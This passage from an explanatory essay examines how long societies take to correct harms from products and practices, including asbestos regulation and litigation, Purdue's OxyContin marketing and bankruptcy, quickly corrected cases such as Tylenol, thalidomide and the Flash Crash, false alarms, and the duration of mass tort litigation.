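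American law had set a much harder test. In 1989 the EPA banned most asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but they objected that the law required the least burdensome adequate remedy and that the EPA had not properly examined anything short of a ban. They also thought some of the benefits were too small. The EPA had estimated that banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years.

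The court's way of counting those lives makes a product that kills slowly harder to ban than an equally deadly one that kills sooner. Economists discount future benefits, giving less weight to a benefit the later it comes. The EPA had discounted from the date of exposure, and the court said it should have used the date of injury. At the EPA's rate of 3 percent a year, preventing a death 40 years from now then counts 31 percent as much as preventing one today. This is ordinary practice in economics, and the court had a point that the agency should treat costs and benefits alike.

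The EPA did not try to ban asbestos again for decades, but American use had already fallen from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to less than a tenth of that by 1990, according to the US Geological Survey. Workplace limits, publicity and lawsuits caused most of the decline. The lawsuits drove the largest producer into bankruptcy in 1982. Measuring the lag to the date of the national ban therefore greatly overstates how long heavy use continued.

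In 2016 Congress removed the requirement that the EPA choose the least burdensome remedy. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind companies were still known to import. Some chlorine manufacturers have up to 12 years to convert their plants. Industry groups challenged the rule in court as too strict, and a steelworkers' union and public health groups challenged it as too weak. Under the Trump administration the EPA said it would reconsider the rule, and in mid-2025 the court paused the case, as the National Law Review's *EPA's 2024 Asbestos Ban Paused as Fifth Circuit Grants Abeyance* (2025) reported. The agency then dropped its plan to reconsider the rule.

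On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the EPA's asbestos ban. Engelhardt (2026), writing for the court in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, found that none of the challengers had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the outcome. The judges did not consider whether the EPA's evidence was sufficient. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that this is the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. The rule leaves asbestos in existing American buildings, where it can still harm people who renovate or demolish them.

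### How Purdue sold OxyContin

The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995, and Purdue Pharma, a private company owned by members of the Sackler family, launched it in 1996. The tablet held a large dose of oxycodone, an opioid, and released it over 12 hours. Its FDA-approved label said this delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug." No clinical trial had tested the idea, and anyone could defeat the slow release by crushing the tablet and swallowing, snorting or injecting the powder. The label warned patients that crushing the tablet would release the drug rapidly, and this warning may also have shown some people how to misuse it.

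Doctors had long kept strong opioids mainly for cancer patients and for pain after surgery. Purdue wanted them to prescribe OxyContin for backache, arthritis and other chronic pain, and had to overcome their fear of addiction. Purdue told them in a promotional video that fewer than 1 percent of patients became addicted. Such claims often rested on a five-sentence letter published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980, which reported four cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who had received an opioid. The letter gave no information about people who took the drugs at home for months. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung et al., 2017) found 608 later works that cited the letter, 81 percent of which did not mention that the patients had been in hospital.

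Purdue invited more than 5,000 doctors, nurses and pharmacists to all-expenses-paid conferences and more than doubled its sales force. It also used prescribing records to find the doctors who wrote the most opioid prescriptions. According to *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (Van Zee, 2009), annual sales of the drug grew from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000.

By 2000 doctors and law enforcement officials in Maine and the Appalachian states were reporting widespread abuse. In July 2001 the FDA removed the sentence about delayed absorption from the label and added its strongest type of warning. The response up to that point had taken about five and a half years from launch, which was quick compared with the responses to cigarettes and asbestos.

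Attributing deaths to OxyContin was harder because people who died had often taken several drugs, and many had no prescription for it. In 2003 Cone and colleagues published a study, supported by Purdue, that classified 919 deaths from drug abuse involving oxycodone. In 889 of them, or 97 percent, at least one other drug could have contributed. That finding made it possible to blame the users or the other drugs, but it is weak evidence of whether the same people would have died if OxyContin had never been on the market.

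### States with triplicate prescriptions

The best evidence on that question comes from five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) that in 1996 required doctors to write prescriptions for strong opioids on triplicate forms, with one copy going to a state agency. Doctors disliked the forms and the scrutiny. When Purdue tested the market before launching OxyContin, its researchers found little interest among doctors in these states and advised against a separate marketing effort there.

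Alpert, Evans, Lieber and colleagues (2022), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, compared these five states with the rest. The five states received less than half as much OxyContin per person in the years after the launch. Overdose death rates in these triplicate states were higher than elsewhere before 1996 but lower soon afterwards, and deaths then grew much more slowly there for two decades. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had about 36 percent fewer overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 if they had started with the same low exposure.

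Five states are a small sample, and several are unusually large, but the result held in comparisons with other large states. Indiana and Michigan, which had dropped triplicate forms shortly before OxyContin arrived, fared like the states that had no such forms. The study cannot fully separate the effect of marketing from that of the forms, which would have discouraged some prescriptions even if Purdue had sent just as many salespeople. The difference in deaths outlasted the forms, which the last of the five states dropped in 2004.

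### The 2007 guilty plea

In May 2007 Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. It admitted that some supervisors and employees had promoted the drug as less addictive and less likely to be abused than other painkillers. The company agreed to pay about $600 million. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and paid another $34.5 million, but none went to prison.

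Sales continued for several reasons. A conviction of this kind normally excludes a company from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes, but the exclusion applied to Purdue Frederick, while Purdue Pharma went on making and selling the tablets. A wider exclusion would have lost Purdue a large share of its customers, but prosecutors had some reason to avoid one, since patients with severe pain relied on the drug. The drug also kept its FDA approval, and by then many doctors habitually prescribed strong opioids for lasting pain, regardless of what Purdue's salespeople told them.

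The penalty was small compared with the profits that followed. Mulvihill (2026) reports in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* that members of the Sackler family received about $10.7 billion from the company between 2008 and 2018, although they said nearly half went to taxes on the business. In its second guilty plea, Purdue admitted misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration from May 2007, the month of the first plea, until at least March 2017. It had claimed to have an effective programme for keeping its opioids off the black market while marketing them to more than 100 prescribers it had good reason to suspect of supplying that market.

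### The 2010 reformulation

In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was much harder to crush and turned into a thick gel in water, fixing the defect that people had been exploiting since the 1990s. Cicero, Ellis and Surratt (2012), in *Effect of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of OxyContin*, surveyed 2,566 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6 percent before the change to 12.8 percent 21 months later. But many of those who gave it up had switched to another opioid, most often heroin.

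Heroin deaths rose steeply in the same period. To test whether the new tablet was responsible, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, ranked states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. Heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been most common, starting almost immediately, as would be expected if the reformulation pushed people towards heroin. A general increase in the heroin supply would not by itself produce that pattern. There was less evidence of a matching fall in total overdose deaths.

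*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) instead looked for the month in which each trend changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. The study concluded that each prescription opioid death that the reformulated tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Injecting also spread hepatitis C. Between 2010 and 2015, infections grew by 222 percent in states with above-average OxyContin misuse and by 75 percent in the others (Powell, Alpert and Pacula, 2019).

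These studies measure what happened to people who were already using the drug. A tablet that is hard to crush may also stop others from starting, though that benefit would build up slowly. If Purdue had launched the safer tablet in 1996, few people would have been addicted to OxyContin and at risk of switching to heroin. Because it came after 14 years of sales, many people were, and changing the tablet without providing much more addiction treatment exposed them to a more dangerous supply.

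### Bankruptcy and the second guilty plea

State attorneys general began a joint investigation in 2016, and Purdue stopped promoting opioids to doctors in February 2018. When it filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, it faced about 2,600 lawsuits. Early in the case, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York banned Purdue from promoting opioids, at the company's request, and later added an independent monitor, according to the court's *Modified Bench Ruling Granting Confirmation* (2025). If the harmful practice is the marketing, the correction lag was 22 years until the company's own decision to stop and nearly 24 until a binding order.

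In November 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to three felonies for giving false assurances to the Drug Enforcement Administration and making illegal payments to encourage prescriptions. Prosecutors charged no individuals. The announced total was $8.3 billion, but the government agreed to collect only $225 million. That amount was part of a $2 billion forfeiture judgment, against which the government credited Purdue up to $1.775 billion for money that went to state, local and tribal governments.

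Purdue's bankruptcy took much longer because courts disagreed over one term of the settlement. The Sacklers offered billions of dollars in return for protection from opioid lawsuits, including lawsuits by people who had never agreed to the deal. The bankruptcy court approved the deal in September 2021, a district court overturned it that December, and an appeals court revived it in May 2023. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* that bankruptcy law did not allow the Sacklers to be protected from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to the deal. The dissenting justices objected that the ruling would deprive victims of a settlement they overwhelmingly supported.

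Under the new plan, claimants keep the right to sue the Sacklers unless they choose to give it up for a larger payment. The family is to pay up to $7 billion over 15 years. The bankruptcy court confirmed the plan in November 2025, and a federal judge sentenced the company on 28 April 2026, more than five years after its plea. The plan took effect on 1 May (Purdue Pharma, *Notice of (I) Occurrence of Effective Date*, 2026). Purdue no longer exists. Its successor, Knoa Pharma, has a board appointed by the states and is charged with helping to combat the opioid crisis. It named a chief executive in July (Knoa Pharma, 2026).

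The government was still pursuing other companies that October, when the pharmacy chain CVS agreed to pay $315 million to settle a 2024 federal lawsuit over opioid prescriptions, according to PBS News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case* (2026).

The years of litigation brought in more money from the Sacklers but left less for many victims. ProPublica and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* found that the estimated payment for a fatal overdose had fallen from $48,000 under the earlier plan to as little as $8,000, and that fewer than half of individual claimants would get any help. Claimants must prove that Purdue made the opioids, but Bloomberg Government reports that some states require pharmacies to destroy old records and that doctors need to keep theirs for only a limited time. Alexis Pluis, whose son died in 2014, told the sentencing judge that she expected to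 receive nothing because she could not find the 23-year-old medical records showing that a doctor had prescribed him OxyContin.

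## Harms that were corrected quickly

Cigarettes, leaded gasoline, asbestos and OxyContin are famous partly because correction was slow, so they can't show how long it usually takes. The European Environment Agency's 2001 case histories have the same bias. The agency asked experts on known hazards to find the first warnings and describe how people had used them. In every case, there had been warnings but no preventive action. The editors also invited industry to submit cases of precaution that had proved unnecessary, but the agency's 2013 volume reports that they received no suitable examples.

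This bias could be large. Suppose 100 new hazards appear every year, and outside pressure stops 90 of them after one year and the other ten after 40 years. The average lag is 4.9 years, so a historian who studied only the slow cases would overestimate it about eightfold. If every hazard does the same damage per year, though, the slow tenth still causes 82 percent of the harm, because 400 of the 490 hazards active at any given moment are slow ones.

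### Tylenol, 1982

In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol, a painkiller sold in capsules. Someone had filled capsules with cyanide and put the bottles back on shop shelves. The first death was on 29 September. By the next day, investigators had found the cyanide, officials had warned the public, and the manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, had started recalling a suspect batch. On 5 October, six days after the first death, the company recalled the capsules nationwide, about 31 million bottles with a retail value of over $100 million. In early November, the FDA issued a rule requiring tamper-resistant packaging.

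Cyanide kills so fast that investigators had little trouble finding the source, especially since three of the dead belonged to one family and had taken capsules from the same bottle. Johnson & Johnson also had little reason to dispute the finding, because a stranger had poisoned the capsules, so the case is weak evidence of how companies behave when their own product is at fault. The fix was also incomplete. The company resumed selling capsules in sealed packages and stopped only in February 1986, after another woman died of cyanide in Tylenol.

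### Thalidomide, 1957 to 1962

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, on 1 October 1957. Pregnant women took it for nausea and sleeplessness, and more than 10,000 children around the world were born with missing or shortened limbs and other malformations. On 15 November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company that he suspected the drug was the cause. A Sunday newspaper reported his suspicion on 26 November, and Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide almost at once. The correction lag in West Germany was just over four years, of which only the last 11 days followed Lenz's warning.

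The malformations thalidomide caused were normally so rare that a cluster stood out, and they appeared at birth, within about eight months of exposure. If the drug had instead caused a common illness in middle age, doctors might have taken decades to connect the two. Even so, the withdrawal came too late for women who had already taken the drug, and affected children were still being born the following summer. Other countries had the same evidence but took longer to act. Canada withdrew thalidomide in March 1962, and sales in Japan continued until that September.

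Thalidomide never reached the market in the United States. The manufacturer Richardson-Merrell applied for approval in September 1960, and the FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer. The law then allowed a drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete. She then read a British report of nerve damage in patients and asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company withdrew the application in March 1962. By then it had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials. In the United States, 17 children were born with malformations, some to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad.

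Kelsey could stop thalidomide without knowing that it caused malformations, because the company had to supply evidence that the drug was safe. Yandell Henderson had proposed the same rule for leaded gasoline in 1925.

### CFCs, 1974 to 1987

Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded gasoline, also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and later in spray cans. CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, so they replaced some dangerous refrigerants. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. They argued that this chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

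The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 13 years after the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone. They signed before scientists had fully established the cause of the Antarctic loss. Aircraft measurements tying it to chlorine came out after the signing.

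The response to CFCs was fast only if measured by the thirteen years from the first warning to the treaty. The original protocol only required industrial countries to halve their use by the end of the century. Later amendments ended production in those countries in 1996, about 66 years after CFCs first went on sale, nearly as long as the 72 years for leaded gasoline in the United States. CFCs also stay in the atmosphere for decades. The European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following 50 years among people who had grown up under a thinner ozone layer.

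### The Flash Crash, 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. The E-mini, a futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, led the fall. One seller offloaded about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 pm, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and the price dropped 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

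At 28 seconds past 2.45, the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. They do this automatically when certain waiting orders would move the price by more than a preset amount, which was six index points for the E-mini. The contract stopped falling and gained more than 40 points in the next three minutes, while some individual shares, which had no such pause, kept falling for minutes. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010) is the source for this account. Duffy chaired the company that owns the exchange and had an interest in praising its safeguards, but FOW also reports, in its summary of the regulators' findings, that selling pressure eased after the pause.

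Other automatic limits worked less well. Circuit breakers that halt the whole market had existed since shortly after the 1987 crash, but at that time of day only a 20 percent fall would have triggered them, and the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10 percent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules. According to Duffy, this sent orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers and made the falls worse.

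The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved new limits on 10 June, five weeks after the crash. Trading in a share would pause for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes (SEC, 2010). The exchanges had proposed the rule themselves, which helps explain the quick approval. It began as a trial covering only the companies in the S&P 500, and the SEC (2010) extended it to the Russell 1000 index of large companies that September. The SEC approved a more refined system in May 2012, with a planned start in February 2013, according to Davis Polk's *SEC Approves “Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Tighter Circuit Breakers*.

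Charging anyone took much longer. On 11 February 2015, four years and nine months after the crash, US prosecutors filed a criminal complaint against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, filed its own case that April. It alleged that Sarao's program had run for more than two hours just before the plunge and had put almost $200 million of selling pressure on the E-mini (CFTC 2015). Five days after the crash, Duffy had testified that the CME's preliminary review found no trading on its exchange that contributed to the fall in share prices.

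Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, as Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing his help in catching other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). How much he contributed to the crash is still uncertain.

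The Flash Crash has two correction lags. The pause stopped the fall in the E-mini within minutes, but it did not address spoofing. The CFTC alleged that Sarao used his program on over 400 trading days between April 2010 and April 2015, almost all of them after the crash, and that he earned more than $40 million trading E-minis over that period.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012 it set out to install new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere without testing the program afterwards.

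The eighth server received 212 customer orders when the market opened on 1 August, and kept sending out trades for each of them. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. It lost over $460 million.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Senior staff saw the positions growing soon after the opening but couldn't tell where they came from. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old program on those servers as well.

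The trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second. An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic limits on their orders, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met this requirement. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk traded on leftover test data, and it had fixed only that fault.

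In October 2013, fourteen and a half months after the failure, the SEC (2013) announced charges and a $12 million settlement in its first case under the rule. The penalty was less than 3 percent of what Knight lost on the day of the failure.

### Conditions for a quick correction

These cases suggest that five conditions might shorten a lag: the injury is acute and visible, as with cyanide; it has one identifiable source; users have a ready substitute, such as another painkiller or sedative; one actor can stop the practice alone, as Johnson & Johnson could; and automatic limits, like the five-second pause, are already in place. American drug approval worked similarly, although Kelsey had to keep objecting. The table shows which of these conditions the four slow cases met.

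| Condition | Cigarettes | Leaded gasoline | Asbestos | OxyContin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute, visible injury | No | Only in factory workers | No | Yes |
| One identifiable source | Yes, the product | Partly; paint and food cans also held lead | Partly; many firms used it | Partly; many victims took several drugs |
| Ready substitute | No, for addicted smokers | Yes, alcohol | For many uses | Not for addicted users |
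| One actor able to stop it | Only Congress | Yes, Ethyl in the 1920s | No | Yes, Purdue |
| Automatic limits beforehand | No | No | No | Partly; prescription forms in five states |

Leaded gasoline does not fit the list well. By 1925 workers' deaths were publicly known, alcohol was available as a substitute, and Ethyl could stop sales on its own, which it briefly did. Yet sales resumed, and the American phase-out took until 1995. OxyContin also caused sudden deaths, and Purdue could have stopped promoting it at any time, but the marketing went on for 22 years. CFCs are a different kind of exception, because governments agreed to limit them 13 years after the first warning even though many companies made them and nobody could identify a person they had injured.

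The five conditions leave out who loses money while the harm continues. Knight was losing its own money, and Johnson & Johnson stood to lose a valuable brand. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected to sell the replacements. Ethyl, the cigarette companies and Purdue all earned more the longer they continued. Who loses money seems to separate the fast cases from the slow ones better than any of the five conditions, although thalidomide was profitable too, and Grünenthal withdrew it only after the newspaper report. All of this is a guess from nine hand-picked cases, which can't show how much any condition shortens a lag.

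Unlike the other conditions, automatic limits can work before anyone knows the cause. The CME's computers paused the E-mini almost five years before prosecutors named Sarao. But such a limit needs something to measure and a sensible threshold set in advance. Share prices are easy to measure, but few laboratories in 1930 could measure the lead in children's blood.

### False alarms

Quick action can also be a mistake. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million. The expected epidemic never came. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and six patients had died.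 The syndrome affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government suspended the campaign after vaccinating about 40 million people. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

The decision was defensible in March because previous new strains had led to epidemics, and in 1957 most of the vaccine had arrived too late. One adviser had instead suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease reappeared. By some accounts, the head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others rejected this idea privately during a break in a meeting, because too many people might fall ill before the vaccine reached them. Stockpiling would have avoided the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, but in an epidemic it could have led to many more deaths.

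Swine flu is one of four cases that Hansen and Tickner accepted as false alarms in their review of 88 alleged ones. The others were a requirement to put a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiated food, and extra maize planting in 1971 against a crop disease that did little damage that year. Their list in the European Environment Agency volume classifies 28 of the 88 cases as real risks and 32 as undecided. In another 11, no regulator had acted. The remaining 13 involved other dangers that critics had overlooked, or measures that would have created new risks. Critics of regulation had also called the destruction of the ozone layer a false alarm.

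The result depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. Counting only false alarms and real risks, 4 of 32 cases were false alarms, or one in eight. If every undecided case turned out to be harmless, the figure would be 36 of 64, or more than half. Neither figure is an error rate for regulation in general, since the cases came from people looking for overreaction.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected to the classification itself, which first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that it counted some highly uncertain risks as real. For example, it treated the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin in the soil was dangerous, and regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. Criteria like these could hide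 false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concede that such judgements are partly subjective and that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

They also suggest that false alarms may do less lasting damage, because regulators can quickly notice overregulation. The swine flu vaccination campaign supports this, since it ended within three months of the first vaccinations, but the saccharin warning is a counterexample. Congress required the warning in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, and repealed it only in 2000, after scientists had concluded that the mechanism did not apply to people. The correction took 23 years, which is longer than Purdue marketed OxyContin.

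## Why mass injury litigation takes so long

The Tylenol recall, the withdrawal of thalidomide and the five-second pause in the E-mini all happened without a court order. American courts usually deal with a dangerous product much later, after many people have sued over the same injury. Lawyers call these lawsuits collectively a mass tort, and a large one commonly lasts about a decade.

### From the first lawsuit to the last payment

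A mass tort begins as separate lawsuits in many courts. If the federal lawsuits raise the same factual questions, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of seven federal judges, can send them all to one judge for everything before trial. The combined proceeding is called a multidistrict litigation, or MDL. According to Stanford Law School (2023), MDLs accounted for about 1 percent of pending federal civil cases in 1991 and more than half thirty years later.

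The judge appoints a few lawyers to lead the case for all the plaintiffs. They demand the company's internal files and question its employees under oath. This stage, called discovery, can take years, but the lawyers do it once instead of thousands of times. The judge may also order each plaintiff to fill in a fact sheet about the product, the dates of use and the illness.

The judge then holds hearings on whether the experts' methods are sound enough for a jury to hear their testimony. Plaintiffs have to prove both that the product can cause the disease and that it caused their own case, and the second is often much harder. Suppose a chemical raises the number of cancers among its users from 100 to 140. It has caused 40 cancers, but 100 of the 140 patients would have fallen ill anyway, so the chance that it caused any particular patient's cancer is 29 percent. A civil plaintiff normally has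 to show that the product more likely than not caused the illness, so all 140 could lose unless there is evidence to distinguish the 40. The chance exceeds 50 percent only if the product more than doubles the risk. The states that sued the tobacco companies largely avoided this problem because they claimed the cost of treating smokers as a group.

If the judge admits the experts' evidence, he or she usually picks a few test cases, called bellwethers, for trial. The verdicts don't bind the other plaintiffs, but both sides use them to estimate what the remaining claims are worth. Either side can appeal a verdict. After a settlement, administrators still have to check medical records and decide what each person gets. A company that fears owing more than it can pay may also file for bankruptcy, which halts the lawsuits against it.

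Few plaintiffs get a trial of their own. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Statistical Analysis of Multidistrict Litigation Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407* (2025) counts 1,112,750 cases that had left MDLs since 1968. The panel had sent only 17,678 of them, or 1.6 percent, back to their original courts for trial.

### How long an MDL lasts

*Duration of Large MDLs* (Rabiej 2022) measures how long multidistrict proceedings with more than 1,000 cases last, which the panel's totals do not show. It lists twelve that began between 2007 and 2012. By January 2022, eight had finished, meaning five or fewer cases remained. These eight took 8 to 11.3 years, with a median of 9. The other four were still open after at least 10.5 years, and one had 49 percent of its cases left. Including these four raises the median to 9.6 years.

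Smaller proceedings can be much quicker. *An Empirical Evaluation of Proposed Civil Rules for Multidistrict Litigation* covers 116 mass tort MDLs that began between 2008 and 2018 and contained from three to 40,533 cases. They were open for between 118 and 3,811 days (10.4 years).

Size alone does not determine how long an MDL takes. The largest product MDL of recent years was brought by military personnel and veterans who said that defective 3M earplugs had damaged their hearing. The panel created it in 2019, and 3M agreed to pay $6 billion in August 2023, resolving about 250,000 lawsuits, according to Advocate's *Multidistrict Litigation (MDL) vs. individual cases*. That was exceptionally fast, though 3M had also paid $9.1 million in a 2018 settlement. The earplug cases also distort the national figures. In the year to September 2025, the Florida court that handled them accounted for 90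 percent of all MDL cases that ended.

These durations start when the panel combines the cases into an MDL, so they omit the years in which people used the product, fell ill and sued individually. They can end before the last claimant is paid. They also exclude lawsuits in state courts, where most people with asbestos claims have filed.

### Asbestos in the courts

According to RAND's *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), most mass torts over toxic products end within a few years, either because the scientific evidence doesn't support the claims or because the parties settle. But asbestos litigation became the longest-running mass tort in American history. Selikoff published his study of insulation workers in 1964, but workers won few significant victories until *Borel v. Fibreboard* in 1973. In that case the Fifth Circuit held that manufacturers could be liable to an insulation worker without proof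 of negligence. It also let him collect his full damages from any one of them, which mattered because insulators had often handled several companies' products.

Lawsuits remained slow and expensive. Lawyers had to prove that asbestos caused the disease and that the worker had breathed a particular company's asbestos, and the companies fought both points. By the mid-1980s, law firms had learned to file hundreds of claims together. Defendants often settled the whole group, including weak claims, to limit their costs and their risk of a large verdict. The firms then organized mass medical screenings at or near workplaces to find more clients. By 1995, ten firms were filing three-quarters of the new claims against the main defendants.

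About 730,000 people had filed asbestos claims by the end of 2002. Juries decided only 1,570 claims between 1993 and 2001, and at that rate they would have needed more than 4,000 years to decide all 730,000. Some judges tried shortcuts. In 1990 Judge Robert Parker in Texas had a jury decide liability for about 3,000 workers at once, and he applied the damages awarded in sample cases to similar workers. Eight years later, an appeals court threw out the verdicts because the procedure had violated the defendants' right to due process.

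The federal panel sent all federal asbestos cases to Judge Charles Weiner in 1991. By September 2004 he had received more than 107,000, of which 366 had gone back for trial and about 74,000 had been dismissed. Most of the closed cases ended without compensation or a decision on liability, although some plaintiffs could file again if they became ill.

About 20 companies facing asbestos claims negotiated a class settlement that would have covered everyone who might make a claim against them in future. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) and a similar deal in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999). One difficulty was that people who were already ill wanted large payments immediately, while people who might fall ill decades later needed the money to last. After these rulings, new claims surged and more manufacturers went bankrupt, so lawyers pursued companies with weaker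 connections to asbestos. By 2002, at least 8,400 companies and other entities had become defendants.

RAND estimates that defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion by then. Of that, $21 billion went to their own legal and related costs, and $19 billion went to the claimants' lawyers and expenses. The claimants received the remaining $30 billion, or 42 percent. They received about $41,000 each on average, although the amounts varied greatly with the illness.

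### Bankruptcy

Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It could still pay its debts, but it expected an enormous number of future claims. The court approved its reorganization in October 1988. A trust took over all the asbestos claims, with an estimated liability of about $2 billion. The trust's assets, which included 80 percent of the company's shares, were valued at more than $3 billion.

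The estimate was far too low. The trust initially paid claims in full, but in 1990, two years after it began paying, a judge stopped all but the most urgent payments. They resumed in 1995 at 10 percent of each claim's agreed value, and the trust cut the rate to 5 percent in 2001. Ordinary claimants could collect from Manville in only about two of the first 13 years after the bankruptcy filing.

Eight asbestos companies, including Manville, had completed this kind of reorganization by the end of 2002. They spent 2.5 to 10 years in bankruptcy, and the average of 6.6 years is about as long as Purdue needed. National Gypsum was the quickest, but the body set up to pay its claims ran short of money and filed for bankruptcy itself in 2002.

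There is a good case for bankruptcy when a company really cannot pay everyone. Without it, the first people to win verdicts might take all the money, leaving nothing for a worker whose cancer appeared 20 years later. Since the 1990s, a special provision of bankruptcy law has let courts direct all present and future asbestos claims to a trust. But at least 75 percent of current claimants have to support the plan for the trust, which gives a great deal of power to law firms with many clients who are only slightly ill.

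Companies have also restructured to keep money away from claimants. In 1986 the asbestos manufacturer Raymark created a subsidiary called Raytech. After a series of transactions, Raytech owned the only two profitable divisions and none of the asbestos liability. A court ruled in 1988 that Raytech was liable anyway, but Raytech filed for bankruptcy and argued the question again. The courts did not settle it until 1998, and in 2002 the parties were still setting up a trust for the victims.

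Johnson & Johnson denies that its talcum powder caused cancer, but it has repeatedly tried to resolve the cancer claims by putting a subsidiary into bankruptcy. A judge rejected its third attempt in March 2025, according to the Lawsuit Information Center, a website run by a law firm that represents plaintiffs. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) shows that 67,580 of the 69,342 cases ever included in the talc MDL were still pending in January 2026, more than nine years after the panel created it.

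### Roundup in 2026

Monsanto introduced the weed killer Roundup in 1974, with glyphosate as its active ingredient. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic", but the EPA has concluded that it is not likely to cause cancer in people who use it as directed. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, has faced about 200,000 claims, mostly over non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports that only a couple of dozen have reached a jury. Bayer won some of those trials, but a Georgia jury awarded plaintiffs $2.1 billion.

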